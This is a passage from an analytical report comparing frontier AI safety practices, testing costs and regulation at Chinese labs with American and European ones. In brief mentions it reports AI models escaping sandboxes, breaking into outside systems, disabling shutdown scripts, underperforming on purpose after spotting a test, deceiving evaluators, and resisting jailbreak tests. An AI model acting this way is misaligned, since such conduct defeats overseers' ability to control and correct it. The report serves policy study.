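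Some indicators also suit Western companies better. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the information-sharing indicators include a G7 reporting scheme and a European Union code of practice. In the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute conceded that self-governance and information sharing, on which it scores companies, are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that companies have less need to govern themselves where the state already regulates them.

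The institute has tried to correct for this. It gives the graders a guide to Chinese regulation, and the panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The graders are also harder on Chinese companies in some areas than in others. In 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- for current harms, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta and xAI. That grade depends partly on standard safety tests, which outsiders can run without the company's help.

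All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment. Bias about governance can't explain that grade, because whistleblowing and lobbying don't count toward it. Tests that the companies ran but didn't publish could explain part of it. The experts gave xAI a D- in the same area after it published a small set of tests, so a Chinese company could probably improve its grade with a modest report.

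The index has a small sample and leaves out six of the nine Chinese developers compared here, including Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent. Its evidence also predates Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's hacking test. The index is therefore useful for showing large differences between a few companies, but adding one Chinese company could change the average for China.

### Meta, xAI and Mistral

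If resources explained the gap, rich companies would do about as much safety work as the leaders. xAI is the clearest counterexample. It has published a framework with numerical thresholds, but the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a release decision. Its tests of Grok 4.1 covered biology, chemistry and hacking but not automated AI research. They also showed that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor.

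Alibaba's score also suggests that money alone isn't enough to produce a large safety programme, since Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai and scored almost the same. But the four highest-scoring companies in the index are all very rich, and no company with modest resources came close to them, so money may still be necessary.

Meta is harder to classify. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, and it tested Muse Spark for biology, hacking and loss of control, in some areas both with and without refusal training. It then added safeguards that it judged enough to reduce the biological and chemical risk to "moderate or lower". Meta's models were behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could have argued that much of this work was unnecessary because more capable models were already available. Nathan Labenz thinks Meta reasoned that way when it released Llama, but by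 2026 it was doing much of the work anyway.

Meta had plenty of money throughout, so money alone can't explain why it improved. Over the same period, its models got better, its AI leadership changed, and legal deadlines for safety reporting approached in the United States and Europe. The graders noticed a different attitude to risk after the change of leadership, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of the new laws. Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights private, unlike Llama's, so filters and monitoring were more worthwhile.

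Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. It has no published framework, and the institute found no dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3. According to the graders, its leaders consistently play down frontier risk. Like DeepSeek, Mistral is much smaller than the leading American labs, has weaker models, and releases open weights. But unlike DeepSeek, it doesn't operate under China's political system and restrictions on independent non-profits.

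A lab can therefore do very little frontier safety work for reasons that aren't specific to China. We can't tell from Mistral's case which of the features it shares with DeepSeek matters most, and the opinions of Mistral's leaders may matter more than any of those features. Open weights are less likely to be the main cause, because Grok 4.1 was a closed model and xAI still failed on safety.

A company doesn't need one of the world's strongest models to write a frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Cohere, a Canadian company that makes models for businesses and is not at the frontier, scored lowest, at 8%. G42, a technology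 group in Abu Dhabi, also had a framework. The scores measure only the quality of the documents.

The same research shows that American companies also accept the follower argument. A Chinese lab that reasons "others have already released this" is using a more relaxed version of it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development when a model approaches a dangerous level. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently.

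### Do two companies account for the American lead?

Labenz says much of the reported gap would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic, though the remaining American companies would still have "a pretty slim edge". He was talking about the whole field, which has 10 to 12 companies in each country by a generous definition, and he relied mainly on tests of safeguards.

The index allows a rough check. In Summer 2026 the five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59, so those two companies account for a little under half of the American lead. If Google DeepMind is left out too, the gap shrinks to about a quarter of a point, small enough that a change of graders could matter. Labenz also puts Google somewhat ahead of the rest, and the index supports his claim better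 when Google is grouped with OpenAI and Anthropic than when it isn't.

The evidence supports his claim much less well on risk assessment, the area closest to dangerous-capability testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, all got an F. In grade points, the American companies lead by 1.78 on average, and leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic reduces the lead only to 1.43. Even Meta and xAI had published tests for biological and cyber risks that the Chinese companies had not.

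## Money, computing power, staff and time

The American companies that publish tests for biological and cyber risks all have far more money than a Chinese start-up. Whether that explains the difference in safety work depends on which tests a lab is missing. Sending a few hundred harmful requests to a model costs very little, while recruiting biologists for a controlled trial or checking every customer's requests for signs of an attack costs much more.

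### What testing would cost a start-up

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, based his estimate of the cost of testing on the budgets of two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. Large companies pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, he guessed that training it would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. At the low end, testing would add 0.1% to the cost.

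No Chinese start-up has a budget like that. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish their accounts. Z.ai spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. That is about $460 million at the exchange rate used in South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026). MiniMax spent $252.8 million, according to a company statement carried by Kosmo.

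Z.ai and MiniMax both spent faster on research in the first half of 2026. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* gives 2.13 billion yuan for Z.ai, and MiniMax (2026) reported $296.9 million. The table shows the share of each company's research budget that Alexander's $25 million programme, or one the size of METR, would take. The 2026 rows estimate the full year by doubling first-half spending.

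| Company and year | Research budget | $25 million programme | $5 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, 2025 | About $460 million | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Z.ai, 2026 | About $634 million | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $253 million | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax, 2026 | $594 million | 4.2% | 0.8% |

The $25 million programme would take 4% to 10% of the start-ups' yearly research spending, which is 40 to 100 times the 0.1% that Alexander estimates testing would add to the cost of training GPT-6. The true difference is bigger, because a year's research spending also covers salaries and failed experiments, while his percentage is of a single training run. But he may have overestimated the cost of GPT-6. If OpenAI trained it for $2.5 billion, testing would add 1%, and the start-ups' share would be only four to ten times as large.

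A start-up also probably needs less than $25 million. METR and Apollo test models from several companies, while Z.ai would have to test only its own. Z.ai's 1,094 permanent employees cost an average of about $180,000 each in 2025, including shares. At that rate, $25 million would pay for about 139 people, equal to about an eighth of its permanent staff. A team of 20 would cost $3.6 million a year, less than 1% of the research budget, though computing power and outside experts would be extra.

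People who work at AI labs told Alexander that the cost is about ten times his figure, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. For a $25 billion training run, that would be $250 million, almost exactly MiniMax's whole research budget for 2025. But a delay would cost a small company less, because the cost depends on how much business the company does. MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $4.5 million a week. A week's delay would cost it only part of that, since customers can keep paying for the old model while the company tests the new one. The cost of losing customers to a rival that launches first is harder to estimate.

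Lack of resources was a much stronger explanation a few years ago. According to GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025), Z.ai spent 84.4 million yuan on research in 2022 and 528.9 million in 2023. Alexander's programme would have cost about twice Z.ai's research spending in 2022 and about a third of it in 2023.

### Did more money bring more tests?

Both companies lose a lot of money. MiniMax's adjusted loss for the first half of 2026 was $293 million, so $25 million is about 15 days of losses. But investors have been willing to cover these losses. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and raised another HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.

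MiniMax also cut its spending on sales and distribution from $87 million in 2024 to $51.9 million in 2025. The $35 million it saved would have paid for Alexander's programme with $10 million left over. MiniMax could have afforded the tests if it had thought them important, though a company with such large losses has many other uses for the money.

Z.ai raised about HK$5 billion when it listed on 8 January 2026. Five months later, it released GLM-5.2 without publishing any results of its own for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards, as CAISI noted. Investors briefly valued the company at more than HK$1 trillion that month, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). If a lack of money had been holding back Z.ai's safety tests, it should have published more of them after the listing.

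Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that Z.ai had planned to spend about 70% of the money from its listing on developing its models, and the rest on its platform, partnerships and working capital. Safety tests could come under model development, but the breakdown doesn't list them. Five months may be too short to hire and train a safety team, but it is plenty of time to run a refusal test.

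Both companies became more careful later in the year. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and in December MiniMax disclosed that M4 had escaped its sandbox. By then they had more money, but they also had stronger models, so we can't conclude that the money made them more careful.

### Cheap tests and costly ones

A lab that copied CAISI's refusal test for hacking, and tried all 30 requests both alone and with each of the 30 jailbreaks, would need only 930 answers from its model. For comparison, Z.ai's platform had more than 7.4 million registered users in August 2026. Fangcun AI ran its 34 tests of a DeepSeek model without funding from DeepSeek, so DeepSeek could very likely have afforded to run them itself.

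Tests of hacking ability take more work to build, but they aren't expensive to run. At AISI's estimate of $46 an attempt with GLM-5.2, a hundred runs of the simulated network attack would cost $4,600. A start-up doesn't have to build its own tests, because ExploitBench is public, and so is CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 difficult hacking challenges that CAISI developed.

Z.ai already has much of the engineering it would need. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology, Z.ai trains its models in more than 10,000 real software engineering environments, where a model writes code, runs it and gets feedback. The company could presumably add a few dozen environments that contain security flaws.

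Z.ai did test hacking ability once there was a commercial reason to. It has tried to stand out from its rivals with models for programming and cybersecurity. In August 2026, it said that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of reviewing code and finding vulnerabilities, but did worse at the more complex task of exploiting them. It had released GLM-5.2 only two months earlier without any such results. Its budget and staff can't have changed much in that time. More likely, hacking skill had become a selling point, the company had become worried about it, or both. The tests also measured only what the model can do, so they don't show whether its safeguards work.

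Limited resources are a much better excuse for not running expert biology trials. OpenAI's 2024 trial needed 100 participants, and a lab has to run a new trial for each model it wants to assess. Even Anthropic ran no such trial for Opus 4.7. The budgets of METR and Apollo are a poor guide to what these trials cost, because neither organisation specialises in biology.

But a lab that can't afford a trial can still ask its model difficult questions about viruses or have it look for mistakes in laboratory procedures. These tests are less informative than a trial, but they would at least show whether the lab had reason to worry. Most Chinese labs haven't published those either.

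### Competition for chips

Chinese labs are short of computing power as well as money. Z.ai says demand has exceeded its supply since February 2026. By the end of March it had raised API prices to 83% above their level at the end of 2025, and demand was still higher than it could meet. Ekonomim reports that Z.ai's service got worse at busy times. MiniMax also raised prices because of strong demand and limited capacity, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

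American export controls are a large part of the reason Chinese labs are short of computing power, but not all of it. Brookings notes that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to help Chinese chipmakers.

A lab can use the same chips to train its next model, serve paying customers or run tests, so testing at busy times uses computing power the lab could otherwise sell. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax reports what share of its computing power goes to safety testing. But a simulated network attack costs $46, so a company with a research budget of several hundred million dollars would have to run a great many tests before they noticeably affected its spending.

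To learn what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, the lab should also test a copy with its refusal training removed. This test is more demanding because making the copy takes further training, which can occupy a lot of chips for a model with trillions of parameters. A start-up might reasonably do this for its main model and skip it for minor versions.

Constant monitoring costs more as use of a model grows, because a filter has to check every answer, while a test happens only once for each model. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said that by July 2026 customers were using 20 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as in January. Checking all of that text for dangerous content would also have taken 20 times as much work.

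This cost would affect MiniMax more than a company with high profit margins. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million and a gross profit of $20.8 million after the direct costs of providing its products. If monitoring added 5% to those direct costs, MiniMax would pay another $4.8 million and its gross profit would fall by 23%. The 5% is only an illustration, and a good filter may cost less. But a company that competes on price has a strong reason to avoid even small increases in the cost of each answer.

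Chip shortages can help explain weak monitoring at start-ups, but they can't explain much about the models these companies release, because a company can't monitor how other people use published weights. Chinese services already filter political content, and a company could probably use some of the same software to look for questions about weapons.

### Small teams and frequent releases

MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them (about 285 people) in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The same share at Z.ai would be about 810 people. A safety team of 20 would take 7% of MiniMax's research and development staff but only 2.5% of Z.ai's. These headcounts don't show how many people at either company already work on safety.

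MiniMax doesn't seem to lack skilled people. *MiniMax passes Hong Kong stock exchange listing hearing, document shows* (Bu, Pomfret and Wu) reports that MiniMax's researchers include former employees of Microsoft, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Some of them could surely run a hacking benchmark, but MiniMax also wants them to improve its next model.

A company could instead hire safety researchers from universities or work with them. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's database shows Chinese researchers publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier AI safety by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023. Many of these papers are about problems a lab would test for, such as deception and AI systems copying themselves. A nationwide shortage of expertise is therefore a weaker reason for limited safety work than it was in 2023.

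Time may be scarcer than staff, at least at Z.ai. It released GLM-5-Turbo, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4 between January and late November 2026, about one every eight weeks. It made GLM-5.3 better at programming and long tasks entirely by training the same underlying model further. This produces new versions quickly, but it can change what a model refuses as well as what it can do, so the lab can't rely on the previous version's test results. It can, however, rerun the same tests at little extra cost.

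MiniMax's schedule is less hurried. Its listing document dates M1 to June 2025 and M2 to October 2025. M3 followed in the first half of 2026 and M4 in December. The average gap between main models was therefore six months, which is enough time to do much more than a refusal test.

The time between finishing a model and launching it matters more than the number of launches, but labs rarely disclose it. The Cognitive Revolution lists a December 2025 ChinaTalk episode called "How Z.ai Builds, Benchmarks & Ships in Hours". If the title is literally true, Z.ai has time to run automatic tests before a launch, but not tests that need people to plan attacks or study the results. However, a podcast title is weak evidence and may exaggerate.

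Labs that publish weights can also easily get more time for testing by selling the model as a service first and releasing the weights later. Moonshot and Z.ai have both already left gaps of up to two weeks between the two. During the gap, the company earns money and can still add filters or withdraw the model if it finds something alarming. The delay doesn't protect against dangers in the service itself, but it lets a lab launch quickly and still do more testing before it releases the weights, which can't be undone.

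### Large companies and start-ups in China

If scarcity is the main problem, China's large technology companies should do more safety work than its start-ups. Nathan Labenz got the impression on his trip that they do, naming Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group and, with less confidence, ByteDance. At one of the large companies he visited, the head of AI security came to the meeting with the general counsel and the heads of marketing and communications. Having a head of AI security suggests that the company takes the subject seriously, and the presence of the other executives suggests that it also wanted to make a good impression.

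Labenz suggested age as another reason, besides money and fear of angering the government, because these older companies may have developed careful habits over time. A company like Ant that moves people's money has to be careful about any software it adds to its systems, even if it has never considered the risk of biological weapons.

Of these reasons, only money belongs to the resource explanation. Fear of the government belongs to the rules explanation, and companies careful for that reason should concentrate on what the government asks for. If large companies are careful because of old habits in banking or online shopping, they should be good at preventing fraud and data leaks, but not necessarily at testing whether their models help with weapons. A start-up that suddenly became rich would have the money without the profitable older business or the habits, so the lack of published results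 for GLM-5.2 after Z.ai's listing counts against money as the main reason.

The companies' publications don't support Labenz's impression very well either. The summary of Concordia AI's July 2026 report doesn't name the five developers that had published safety evaluations. Alibaba did no better than Z.ai in the AI Safety Index. SemiAnalysis's percentages can't be used to rank the companies fairly.

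Start-ups have made some of the most informative disclosures, including Moonshot's hacking test of Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's account of M4's escape. If Alibaba or Tencent has done as much testing for severe risks, it has kept most of the results private.

Tests of the models don't separate large companies from small ones either. Moonshot and DeepSeek are both start-ups, but Moonshot's model resisted the old "Do Anything Now" jailbreak and DeepSeek's didn't, so being small can't explain DeepSeek's failure. One jailbreak is little evidence, but blocking such a well-known prompt shouldn't take a large budget.

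Labenz may still be right about work that outsiders can't see. Large companies could be better at monitoring their services, for example, and a shortage of chips and staff would hurt start-ups most in that area. A lack of resources could plausibly explain why a start-up has weak monitoring and no expert biology trials, but it doesn't explain why so many Chinese labs, including Alibaba, have published results from so few of the cheap tests.

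## What Chinese rules require, and what people in the labs say

Chinese labs do run some inexpensive tests, because they can't launch a chatbot in China without them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. If the labs mostly do the safety work the state asks for, we should be able to learn a lot about which tests they run from what the assessment covers.

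### How a chatbot gets approved

The assessment comes from a regulation called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the assessment applies to providers whose models could sway public opinion or mobilise people. To pass, a provider has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The criteria don't include a model's ability to break into computers or alter viruses.

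A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into tests with numerical thresholds. It has 31 categories of risk, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, and applies from the collection of training data to monitoring after launch. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants approval has an obvious reason to meet it.

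Nathan Labenz described the procedure on The Cognitive Revolution after his visit in July 2026. The company gives its provincial authority access to the product, often by handing over an API key. Provincial officials test it, and if they approve, the CAC does a national review. Services that pass go on a public registry.

The registry doesn't list every new model. A company's first service gets a thorough review, while an update that officials consider incremental seems to get a lighter one. Labenz couldn't find out how officials decide which updates are incremental. This matters for frontier safety because a model can become much better at hacking through a series of updates. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the same underlying model further, and a reviewer looking for new kinds of political content might reasonably have called that a small change.

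### The launches held up in 2023

The Chinese government has delayed the country's AI companies before. As Labenz understands it, several had language models ready to launch in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, but national officials told them to wait until there were standards to meet. The wait lasted about six months. He heard this from people he doesn't name.

The delay shows that Beijing will hold up a launch when it is worried about a product. It is weaker evidence that labs will pay for tests when they have to, because in 2023 the labs were waiting for officials to write the standards.

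More recent experience is better evidence. Start-ups such as Z.ai and MiniMax run public services in China, so they have had to prepare for the same reviews as Alibaba with far fewer staff. Labenz heard that companies talk to regulators weekly and sometimes daily, and that the reviews now rarely cause long delays. So a start-up can fit required tests around a fast release schedule, and testing a model on a few hundred requests for help with hacking would add little work.

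None of these companies publishes what the reviews cost, though, and required tests may leave less time for voluntary ones. If a lab's ten safety staff all spend their time preparing for regulators, nobody is left to write virology questions for voluntary tests. In that case, the rules and the shortage of staff would both contribute to the lack of voluntary testing.

### Open weights and services abroad

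Chinese regulators mostly treat AI as a product offered to users. *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, describes binding rules for specific types of AI, such as recommendation algorithms, along with voluntary standards. A company's duties depend on the service it runs and how that service could affect the public, and they don't get stricter when its model becomes able to help with an attack.

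Suppose Moonshot publishes a model's weights. A company in Hangzhou that builds a public chatbot on the model has to go through approval and add filters. A hosting company in Texas doesn't, and neither does a criminal who runs the model on rented servers in a third country. The Chinese review therefore does very little to protect people outside China from misuse of the weights.

Labenz had the impression that people in China expect other countries to regulate the businesses that run these models much as China does. He thinks Chinese officials are also comfortable with open weights because they could eliminate a dangerous model within China, if necessary by looking for unusual electricity use. He doubts any other government could do the same.

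Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Unlike the rules for services, these controls would depend on how advanced a model is. However, Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai for the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues) that lab leaders said the government was not pressuring them to close their models. He suggests that the labs may not have been told, that officials may disagree among themselves, or that the planned restriction may be narrower than it sounded. Export controls might be meant to keep valuable technology in China, but they could also keep some dangerous models away from foreign attackers.

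American labs work under a different kind of law. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. So the law now requires some of what American companies publish. This can't explain how the gap began, because Anthropic published its first framework more than two years before SB 53 took effect, but a comparison made in late 2026 partly reflects the difference in laws.

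Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, want Chinese regulators to require frameworks like these and tests for catastrophic risks. They say the current measures are aimed mainly at content and ordinary security problems.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials know about the risks that the approval process leaves out. On 14 September 2026, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies.

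The section on models in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes risks that would be familiar to US safety researchers. The committee warns of models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do and refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose after recognising a test, or broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve a test score. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself at a speed and in a direction that people can't predict or control.

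TC260 also recognises that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that the developer can't update every copy. A lack of awareness of these problems at the regulator is therefore unlikely to explain why there are no rules on open weights.

The same list of risks includes foreign export controls, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Here too, the word *anquan* is broad enough that a Chinese official can sincerely call access to Nvidia chips a safety issue.

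The framework does not legally require labs to test anything. Zhang and colleagues call the earlier editions non-binding guidance, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes the third as recommendations. TC260 proposes grading risks by where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The intelligence criterion is the closest to the capability thresholds in American frameworks. The committee's opening principles also make promoting innovation the "first priority".

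The earlier editions allow a rough test of how much labs respond to guidance. The Straits Times reports that the first edition, published in September 2024, said nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The second, a year later, added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

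In the nearly two years between those warnings and the summer of 2026, Chinese labs published almost no tests for severe risks, but they kept passing content reviews. This fits the rules explanation well, because the labs did what they had to do to launch products and little of what officials only recommended. But a lab that thought its models were too weak to be dangerous might have behaved the same way, so this doesn't rule out the capability explanation.

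### New rules for agents

Officials are now moving from guidance towards requirements for agents. On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry published a joint policy on AI agents. Earlier rules concentrated on filing, content and data, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The new policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard reports that developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it.

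The mandatory national standard for agents should be more specific. China's standards authority approved the project in July. Xinhua reported that month that the standard is titled Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications (智能体应用安全基本要求), and explained that risks have spread from what a model outputs to what an agent does by itself. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency team. They plan to turn general red lines into testable requirements, which officials could then use to decide which products may enter the market. *The Standard* reported in mid-September that drafting had begun.

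The standard covers agents offered to the public, so it wouldn't apply to agents that a lab is still testing. M4 was still in development when it escaped its sandbox at MiniMax, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face hadn't been on sale either. The standard also seems unlikely to lead to tests for biological risks, because the problems Xinhua lists are information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and agents that drift from what the user intended.

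Related projects have a similar emphasis. Standard setters have published draft requirements for how agents deal with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. Proposals for eight new agent standards mostly cover data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that they also include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led safety benchmark announced in July is aimed at data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

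A draft cybercrime law from January 2026 addresses misuse more directly. It would require AI companies to watch for and report users who generate malicious code in bulk. As far as Labenz knew, it hadn't taken effect by the time of his trip. The final text may be weaker, because companies can lobby over drafts. Regulators once softened a requirement for accurate answers after developers explained that they couldn't guarantee accuracy.

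The main documents differ in legal force:

| Document | Date | Force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Binding | Registration and assessment of public generative AI services |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025 | Recommended standard | Tests in 31 categories, largely content and users' rights |
| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Joint policy of three agencies | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour |
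| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | A wide range of risks, including deception and loss of control |
| Agent security standard | In drafting | Mandatory once issued | Agents offered to the public |

### What officials mean by "loss of control"

President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in July 2026 with a speech that made human control of AI a main theme. In the translation that Labenz read out, Xi said that the more AI advances, "the more rapidly safeguards against loss of control must improve". He also called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems.

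A cynic would say that Xi is worried about the Communist Party losing control of society, and there is some support for this. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The state security minister's September article also mixes safety with political control, warning about hostile forces and political rumours.

But officials can't be talking only about control of society. A machine that copies itself and competes with humans for control is a different concern from online dissent. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website described the 2025 principle as protection against threats to human survival. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack outside systems in real use, The Standard reported. Better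 filtering of political content would not prevent such attacks. Labenz thinks the cynical reading is partly true, which seems right.

Officials may believe what they say about AI, but the language also has diplomatic uses. Xi spoke as China was launching an international AI organisation with 28 other countries. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry repeated that AI must not get out of control, while a China Daily editorial called the executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA.

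What the regulator checks matters more to the labs than whether a speech is sincere. Graylin found that regulators still put content and information security ahead of catastrophic misuse. Paul Triolo, who reported from the same conference, thinks this is beginning to change. They may both be right if officials' thinking has changed faster than their inspections.

### What people at the labs told visitors

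Graylin reports that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. He found little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and almost none to loss of control. Developers followed the government's rules but already found them burdensome. Several people also told him that American chip controls make AI less safe, because labs with less computing power have less to spare for testing and are more likely to cut corners.

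His evidence comes from conversations around a conference. He doesn't name the people he spoke to about safety, or say which labs they worked for or how many he means by "several". His account is useful as an informed impression, but we can't learn from it whether DeepSeek differs from Moonshot.

The two claims also deserve different amounts of trust. Chinese companies want relief from American restrictions, and the request Graylin heard most often was to remove firms from sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this. A company that wants such relief would likely argue that chip controls harm safety, whether or not more chips would lead it to test more.

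The argument has some merit. Graylin points out that engineers at Chinese labs spend time adapting models to Chinese-made chips when they could be doing other work, including tests. But he also considers the shortage of computing power "a managed condition rather than a crisis", and many useful tests need very few chips.

The claim about compliance is more believable because it doesn't flatter the labs. A company that wants Washington to see it as responsible gains little by appearing to do only what the rules require. However, the wording is Graylin's own summary, and his view may come partly from what regulators told him.

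Leaders of the large technology company were more reassuring, insisting to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks. But they had reason to impress foreign visitors, and they offered no test results.

Labenz's and Graylin's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Labenz was describing one rich, established company and had the impression that start-ups cared less, while Graylin was writing about frontier labs in general. A company's leaders can care about biological weapons and still not assign anyone to test for them if neither customers nor regulators ask for such tests.

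Labenz may be biased. He set out to answer Americans who claim that China doesn't care about AI safety, so he was looking for signs that it does, though he began by saying plainly that Chinese safeguards are weaker. He paid for his own flights and hotels but accepted about six meals from hosts. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, sponsored the episode, yet his conclusions are mostly favorable to China.

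Labenz says he is guessing when he suggests that companies see safety standards as the government's job. He expects them to accept tougher standards without much complaint, because they regard the regulator as legitimate. Graylin's contacts complained about the standards they already had, which partly contradicts that prediction. Labenz wondered whether people at these companies would tell a foreign podcaster if they thought the rules were too strict, and perhaps they were franker with Graylin.

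Few people at the labs have explained their views under their own names. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote about competition and openness, and Eric Xu of Huawei spoke about risks that Chinese developers can't yet feel, but neither described what his company tests. The testimony is still good evidence that many labs take their idea of safety from the regulator, but it gives little evidence of why. A lab might do no more safety work than the regulator requires because it trusts the state, is short of people, or thinks its models are too weak to need more.

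### Universities and state institutes

Universities do most of the research on AI risk in China because so few non-profits there work on it. Labenz found that these academics were mostly conventional professors, interested in reliability and protecting children as well as in more distant dangers. He asked one professor, who had published widely on AI safety, whether colleagues compared estimates over lunch of how likely a catastrophe was. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that.

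Academic interest in AI safety is growing. In July 2026, Tsinghua University in Beijing launched an AI safety hub, whose speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as examples to follow. Professors can develop tests and train people who might later run them at a lab. They are less likely than an independent campaign group to publicly pressure a particular company, and Labenz saw no room in China for politically activist non-profits. He also heard that some people there regard AI safety as a Western scheme to slow China, which could make public criticism of companies even harder.

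The Chinese state has its own testing bodies but no single equivalent of the UK's AI Security Institute. In the account by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo says the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the technical tools for testing, including a large evaluation platform called OpenCompass, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks deserve attention.

Triolo sees little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether a service gets approved. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Zhang and colleagues note that when CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, tested programming models, it considered how often a non-professional could get complete attack code. CAICT is central to standards and evaluations, according to AI Safety in China, but the CAC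 runs the approval process.

So the CAC can stop a launch but mostly checks for things other than severe risks, and the people in China who know how to test for those risks mostly lack that power. The CAC may be starting to widen its focus, since Concordia AI reported in September that it had drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology.

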